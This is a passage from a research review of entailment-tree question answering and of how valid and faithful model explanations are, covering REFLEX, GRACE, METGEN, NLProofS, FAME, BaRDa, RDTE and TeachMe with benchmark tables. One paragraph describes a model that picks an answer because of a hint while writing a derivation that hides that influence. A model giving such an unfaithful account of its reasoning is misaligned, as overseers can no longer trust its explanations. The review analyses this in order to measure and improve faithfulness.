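4. A solver looks for the cheapest way to make the graph consistent. Changing a label costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule costs as much as the confidence or fixed weight attached to the rule. REFLEX then discards the broken rules.

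The model rejected the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle but accepted premises that entail it. Suppose, for illustration, that its confidence was 0.6 in the rejection and 0.9 in each premise and in the inference. If nothing else in the graph interferes, changing the rejected statement to "true" carries a penalty of 0.6, while any other repair carries a penalty of 0.9, so the solver changes that statement. REFLEX did make this change and answered the question correctly.

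Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of rules with true premises whose conclusion is also true. They compared the Entailer model answering directly with the same model plus REFLEX, in percent:

| Test set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339 questions) | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
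| OBQA (500) | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The gain in consistency follows partly from the design, because the solver minimises the total penalty for broken rules and the metric counts broken rules. The "before" column may be more informative. It shows that when the model accepted all the premises of a rule, it rejected the conclusion 12 to 14% of the time. The rules about negations contributed most to the repair. Without them, consistency on EntailmentBank's development questions was 90.4%, compared with 96.1% for the full system.

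Accuracy hardly changed, which is unsurprising, since beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be false. In one case, the model correctly labeled as false the claim that river deltas could always provide freshwater. But it assigned high confidence to the statements that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide freshwater, so the solver changed the correct label to true. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30% to false beliefs that the process did not correct. In about another 30%, the graph lacked a necessary rule, for example that a person with two lungs can survive the loss of one.

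REFLEX's explanations are faithful to the beliefs of the combined model and solver, but no longer to those of the language model alone. The solver edits labels in the graph but leaves the model frozen, so the model would still output "no" if asked about the puddle statement again. REFLEX also builds a new graph for each question, so it does not ensure that the answers to two different questions agree.

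### Comparison with free-form chains of thought

Most language models that explain their answers now do so with a *chain of thought*, reasoning that the model writes out as ordinary text before it answers. It is easy to confuse whether the steps of this reasoning are valid with whether the reasoning reveals what drove the answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls the first *context faithfulness* and the second *process faithfulness*, and measures only the first.

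Ten models answered questions from supplied passages. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps from 437 reasoning chains, counting a step as valid if the passages supported it or it followed logically from them. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, 44% and 49% of the steps were invalid, compared with 29% and 31% on two sets of logic questions from standardised exams.

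These rates overstate how often an ordinary chain goes wrong, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three AI judges had disagreed. The models were also well below the current frontier. Most were open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the three with 27 billion or more failed on 23.8% of steps, compared with 43.7% for the five with 7 to 14 billion. The finding that a correct answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning probably generalises better than these rates. Of the chains with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer.

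Training can widen this gap. Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using rewards for correct answers alone. Its answers improved, but its share of valid steps, as scored by one AI judge, fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded valid steps, the share rose to 74.6% and the answers improved further. This supports the general idea behind Entailer's checks, that a system should evaluate the steps as well as the result.

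None of these figures measures whether a chain shows what caused the model's answer. If a prompt hints that the answer is B, a model can pick B because of the hint but write a valid derivation that never mentions it. A model can also rely on a false step and report it accurately. When the answer is right despite a faulty step, the model may have ignored that step, or a later step may have compensated for the mistake. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering part of the chain and observing whether the answer changes.

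Entailer's answer selection passes that kind of test, as the armor example showed, because the program computes the choice from the scores in the trees. An ordinary chain of thought has no such guarantee, since the model can produce any answer after any text. But a misleading influence could still affect Entailer's answer by changing which premises the model generates or how highly it scores them. The tree would show the resulting premises and scores but not the influence behind them.

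## How did other researchers use, test and criticise this work?

Researchers outside AI2 first used EntailmentBank for its original purpose, testing whether a model can explain an answer it is given. In 2022, several groups tried to beat EntailmentWriter by building each tree one step at a time.

### From one pass to one step at a time

When a tree is written in one pass, a bad early step can spoil everything above it. *METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) splits the job between a controller, which decides which sentences to combine next, and a set of modules, which write the conclusions. Each module handles one type of inference, such as replacing a general term with a specific one, and sees only the sentences it has to combine, so it can't use a fact from elsewhere in the input, as EntailmentWriter often did. Some modules work backwards from the hypothesis and one premise to write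 the missing premise.

Three students checked a sample of steps by hand and judged 70% of METGEN's steps valid, compared with 38% for a version of EntailmentWriter of similar size. METGEN relied on an unstated premise in 2% of steps, and EntailmentWriter did so in 17%.

*Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the search for facts. Its system, IRGR, searches the corpus again after every step, using the hypothesis and the latest step as the query. This helps because the facts deep in a tree may have little in common with the hypothesis. For example, the explanation of why an astronaut needs the oxygen in a space suit includes the fact that a human is a kind of animal, which a search based on the hypothesis alone could easily miss.

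Yang and colleagues addressed a trade-off in stepwise generation. A model given the hypothesis tends to generate invalid steps to reach it, but without the hypothesis it tends to generate valid steps that don't help prove it. The researchers' system, NLProofS, gives the model the hypothesis but uses a separate verifier to score each step, then searches for the tree whose weakest step scores highest. In one example, the premises were that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. EntailmentWriter's conclusion was that the next new moon would occur 28 days after June 2, a date found in neither premise. NLProofS's conclusion was that it would occur 28 days after the last new moon.

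These are the shares of perfect trees on the 340 test questions, in percent:

| System | Year | Task 1: correct leaves given | Task 2: leaves plus distractors | Task 3: whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, 11 billion parameters | 2021 | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| EntailmentWriter, T5-large | 2021 | 33.5 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| METGEN | 2022 | 36.5 | 27.7 | 8.6 |
| IRGR | 2022 | 32.1 | 21.8 | 11.5 |
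| NLProofS | 2022 | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |

The three newer systems use T5-large or models of similar size, yet they matched or beat a much larger model on most tasks. METGEN did so even though it could not have scored above 74%, because its steps never have more than two premises and 26% of the gold trees contain a step with more.

IRGR's improvement came from finding better facts. It quadrupled the 2021 score on Task 3, which uses the whole corpus, but did no better than EntailmentWriter of the same size on Task 1 and only slightly better on Task 2. Its first search alone found every necessary fact for 44.7% of the questions, compared with 34.7% for the 2021 search component. METGEN and NLProofS reused the 2021 search results, so on Task 3 they could not have produced a perfect tree for more than about a third of the questions. Even IRGR got no tree of three or more steps exactly right on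 Task 3.

The NLProofS result is weaker evidence for verification than it appears. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt a one-pass system in their own code, it scored 27.1% on Task 2, compared with 20.9% for the original. Generating one step at a time raised the score to 31.8%, and adding the search and the verifier raised it to 33.3%. About half of the total gain therefore came from implementation details, and the gain from the search and the verifier is no larger than the variation between training runs.

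The verifier mattered far more on RuleTaker, a set of artificial puzzles in which some hypotheses are false. NLProofS answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with the verifier's scores and 67.0% without them. Every hypothesis in EntailmentBank is true, so a system tested on it rarely has to reject anything. Entailer has to reject hypotheses more often because most of the answer options it considers are wrong.

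### Faithful question answering becomes a task

In *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2023), Hong, Zhang and colleagues moved from explaining known answers to the problem Entailer addresses. They treated "faithful question answering" as a separate task and credited it to *Entailer* and to a system by Antonia Creswell and Murray Shanahan. In this task, a system is given a question with several options and must output an answer with an entailment tree. A tree counts as valid if every conclusion follows from the statements directly below it, and as faithful if its final conclusion supports the chosen answer.

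This is a weaker sense of "faithful" than Entailer's, because a system could choose an answer by some other means, then attach a tree that supports it, and still meet the condition.

Other researchers built FAME, a system that can search a corpus, combine sentences or stop. Before choosing an action, it tries out possible continuations and estimates how good a tree each would lead to, a planning method best known from game-playing programs. FAME's verifier was trained partly on Entailer's human annotations.

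In 2023, FAME correctly answered 67.1% of EntailmentBank's test questions with the wrong options restored, compared with 53.1% for Entailer. Both used T5-large. FAME scored only slightly higher on OBQA, with 46.6% against Entailer's 45.6%. The comparison is weak evidence about the full-sized Entailer, which used a model about 14 times larger and had scored 75.2% on OBQA.

Hong and colleagues had three students check the explanations for 50 questions. The students judged the whole explanation sound in 46% of cases for FAME and 24% for Entailer. All of FAME's basic facts were correct, as expected of a curated corpus, compared with only 72.8% of Entailer's. The source of the facts therefore explains part of the difference in overall quality.

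The students also tested the late-2022 versions of two much larger OpenAI models, both now long out of date. GPT-3 answered 86% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 92%, but only 4% of GPT-3's explanations and 14% of ChatGPT's were fully sound. The students applied a strict standard, under which a step that merely repeats a premise is invalid.

On the original task of writing trees from the whole corpus, FAME produced 11.9% perfect trees, about the same as IRGR a year earlier.

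### What makes a step valid?

All the human evaluations so far required someone to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. EntailmentBank's standard was whether a person would typically infer the conclusion, which leaves a wide range between strict logic and a reasonable guess. The most serious criticism of this line of work is that nobody had specified how far a step can depart from strict logic before it becomes invalid.

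In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) found that many human explanations are not logically valid. They translated explanations from three datasets into logical formulas and checked whether the answer followed. In WorldTree, the source of most of EntailmentBank's facts, 61% of the sampled explanations were invalid. The most common fault, in 39% of the sample, was a missing but plausible premise.

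One WorldTree question is which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is the type of seed, and the explanation is that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. This doesn't rule out the environment affecting inherited characteristics too, so the argument needs the premise that it affects *only* acquired ones, which most readers would supply without noticing.

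Valentino and colleagues did not test EntailmentBank, and the figure for WorldTree doesn't carry over directly. EntailmentBank's annotators added missing facts and wrote out the intermediate conclusions, which should have closed some of these gaps. They also never aimed for formal validity. Still, the bean example shows how easily people accept an argument with a gap in it, and EntailmentBank's definition of entailment relies on what people accept.

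### Separating true premises from sound reasoning

A related problem is that people and models tend to accept an inference when they agree with the statements in it. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) introduced a test that separates judging whether an inference is valid from judging whether its statements are true. The test contains 3,000 inferences, of which 1,787 are valid, and 9,000 statements, of which about a quarter are false. About a fifth of the inferences are valid despite containing a false statement, like the earlier proof that a rabbit has six legs.

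The inferences came from EntailmentBank, from Entailer's attempts to prove wrong answers, and from GPT-3. In 2023, GPT-4 judged 87.1% of the statements and 79.2% of the inferences correctly. Its errors were very uneven:

| Kind of inference | GPT-4's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Valid, all statements true | 92.1 |
| Valid, at least one statement false | 75.2 |
| Invalid, at least one statement false | 90.0 |
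| Invalid, all statements true | 42.1 |

GPT-4 accepted most of the invalid inferences whose statements were all true. An example of such an inference is that armor is made of metal and metal conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity. All three statements are true, but conducting heat does not establish conducting electricity. A bad step can be harder to notice when there is no false statement to make the argument look suspicious.

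This matters for explanations of correct answers, where the conclusion is true by definition. It also suggests that checking each premise, as Entailer does, is not enough if the entailment score is unreliable when the premises are true. But the team did not report how Entailer's model performs on BaRDa, and newer models may well do better than GPT-4.

To reduce noise, Clark and colleagues selected the crowdsourced inferences on which annotators agreed most. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases that show where the definition of a valid step is unclear.

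### A stricter test for each step

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) addressed those borderline cases in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*. The colleagues included Clark, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Jansen, so the critique came partly from the people who had built EntailmentBank and Entailer. They argued that earlier annotators had accepted redundant, irrelevant and fallacious arguments because their instructions were too general, covering little more than whether the reasoning goes wrong.

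Their alternative borrows from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. Annotators score each set of premises from 1 to 5 on four questions:

- **Relevance:** does the truth of a premise make a difference to the conclusion?
- **Acceptability:** is the premise true, or would the audience accept it?
- **Redundancy:** does the premise add anything to the others?
- **Sufficiency:** do the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion?

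More than 30 conditions link the scores. For example, if a premise scores 3 or lower on any of the first three questions, the argument can score at most 4 for sufficiency. A sufficiency score of 4 or 5 counts as a pass.

One argument in the resulting dataset, RDTE, concludes that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the canyon's changes include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true and relevant, but they don't show that erosion caused the widening, and the argument scored 2.

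Annotators agreed on 79% of the items in RDTE, compared with 70% for Entailer's data and 61% for the GPT-3 data from which BaRDa drew. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31. The clearer rules probably helped, as did the choice of annotators. Four of the paper's authors labelled RDTE after working out the conditions together, while crowdworkers had labelled the earlier data. Even these experts initially disagreed on about a fifth of the items, so judging validity remained partly subjective despite the detailed rubric.

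### How often did models pass?

GPT-4 and ChatGPT generated the roughly 1,000 arguments in RDTE by breaking hypotheses down into premises. Only 27% of the arguments passed. Nearly half contained an irrelevant premise, and 36% contained a redundant one.

The 73% that failed were raw candidates from a search that is supposed to discard weak arguments, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the models' finished explanations were bad. The sample also includes arguments for wrong answers, most of which ought to fail. The low pass rate mainly shows how much the method relies on filtering out weak arguments.

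Weir and colleagues therefore tested how well various models can tell good arguments from bad. They used the F0.5 score, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because one wrongly accepted step can send a search down a useless branch. With precision P and recall R, it is

`F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)`

The results, out of 100, cover science questions from ARC and questions about Wikipedia articles from HotpotQA:

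| Model | ARC | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entailer, 11 billion parameters | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4 with BaRDa's instructions | 44 | 48 |
| GPT-4 with RDTE's instructions and examples | 59 | 53 |
| Small model trained on GPT-4's judgments | 66 | 56 |

Since 27% of the arguments passed, a filter that accepted every argument would score about 32. Entailer's model was therefore only modestly useful on ARC, the more familiar dataset, and barely useful on HotpotQA. This is partly because Entailer was trained on looser labels, which did not account for some faults that RDTE penalises, such as redundancy. Even so, a step with an entailment score of 0.95 in an Entailer tree may not hold up under close inspection.

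### Better filters, better answers

The team then put the small trained models into TREEWISE, a system that works backwards from a hypothesis until it reaches statements supported by a corpus. With WorldTree as the corpus, TREEWISE's accuracy on EntailmentBank's 340 test questions rose from 72.8% to 79.2% in 2024, or about 22 more correct answers. Accuracy also rose from 69.0% to 73.2% on the same questions with Wikipedia as the corpus, and from 46.1% to 51.3% on HotpotQA.

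This is the best evidence that a stricter standard for steps has practical value, because the answers can be checked against an independent key. The evidence that the trees themselves improved is weaker. Their quality score rose from 71.6 to 75.2 on the EntailmentBank questions with WorldTree, but GPT-4 assigned that score using the RDTE rubric. The small models were trained on GPT-4's judgments under the same rubric, so a higher score partly reflects how closely the trees matched those judgments. GPT-4's sufficiency ratings also agreed only moderately with human ratings (rank correlation 0.61 on ARC and 0.44 on HotpotQA).

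By 2025, some researchers were treating EntailmentBank as too narrow. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite it as a benchmark for deductive proof trees. They argue that scientific reasoning also involves induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (inferring what would explain an observation). They asked ten models to reconstruct the arguments in the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* articles as trees and to label the type of each inference. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, got 41.4% of the steps right.

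That score measures both reasoning and format-following, since a valid inference with an inconsistent label counts as wrong. The judges were three of the ten language models being tested, although their joint verdicts matched human annotations more than 88% of the time. The point about scope holds whatever the scores, because three-quarters of EntailmentBank's steps are substitutions or applications of a rule, so success on it shows little about how a model weighs uncertain evidence.

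### Letting users correct the model

Clark's group also tried to use the explanations to correct errors. If a tree shows which false belief led to a wrong answer, a user can correct that belief. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues presented TeachMe in 2022, a system that stores these corrections in a memory and leaves the model unchanged.

In one of the paper's examples, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe's next attempt includes another false statement, that a magnet can attract copper. After the user rejects this too, TeachMe gives the right answer. When someone later asks about a copper pan, it retrieves the correction and answers correctly at the first attempt.

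For each question, TeachMe retrieves up to five statements from memory and gives them to the model as context. It also forces the model to try a proof that begins with each statement, because the model might otherwise not use what the user said. TeachMe still applies the usual checks, so it can reject a proof based on a correction if the model judges the correction to be false.

The team first tested TeachMe with simulated users, who supplied the key fact whenever it got a training question wrong. With feedback on a quarter of the training questions, its accuracy on new questions came within 1% of its accuracy with feedback on all the training questions. After real users taught it, its accuracy on a hidden test set improved by more than 15%.

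The team made sure that the new questions overlapped in subject with the old ones. Training and test questions in the original QuaRTz dataset rely on different key facts, so the team divided the questions again to create this overlap. The experiments therefore show that a correction about copper helps with other questions about copper, but not that users can make the model better at reasoning in general.

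Correcting beliefs one question at a time also gives no overview of a model's beliefs about a subject. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) aims to provide one by extracting a model's core statements on a whole topic. The term "microtheory" comes from formal logic, where it means a small, coherent part of a larger knowledge base. WorldTree is a handmade equivalent for elementary science that was expensive to build, and the paper presents its method as a way to automate such work. A microtheory could let a user inspect a model's assumptions before asking it anything.

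### Reception in AI alignment

Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with the risks of advanced AI, also supported the work. In April 2022, it recommended a total of $14,459,002 for a group of projects, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. It listed Clark as one of seven recipients under "Truthful and honest AI" but did not state his share. *Entailer* acknowledges the funding, and *BaRDa* thanks Open Philanthropy for inspiring and funding the research.

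The grant preceded *Entailer* by several months. It shows that the funder considered this line of research relevant to alignment, but not that alignment researchers later used the results.

The influence of alignment research on Clark's group is easier to trace. *Entailer* used "truthful" in its own sense, but *BaRDa* adopts Evans and colleagues' definitions of truthfulness and honesty. Clark and colleagues propose measuring truthfulness indirectly by accuracy on statements, and honesty indirectly by accuracy on inferences. They reason that a system that really believes birds can fly should also accept that sparrows can. The second measure is much less direct than the first, because a model could recognise every valid inference and still assert things it does not believe.
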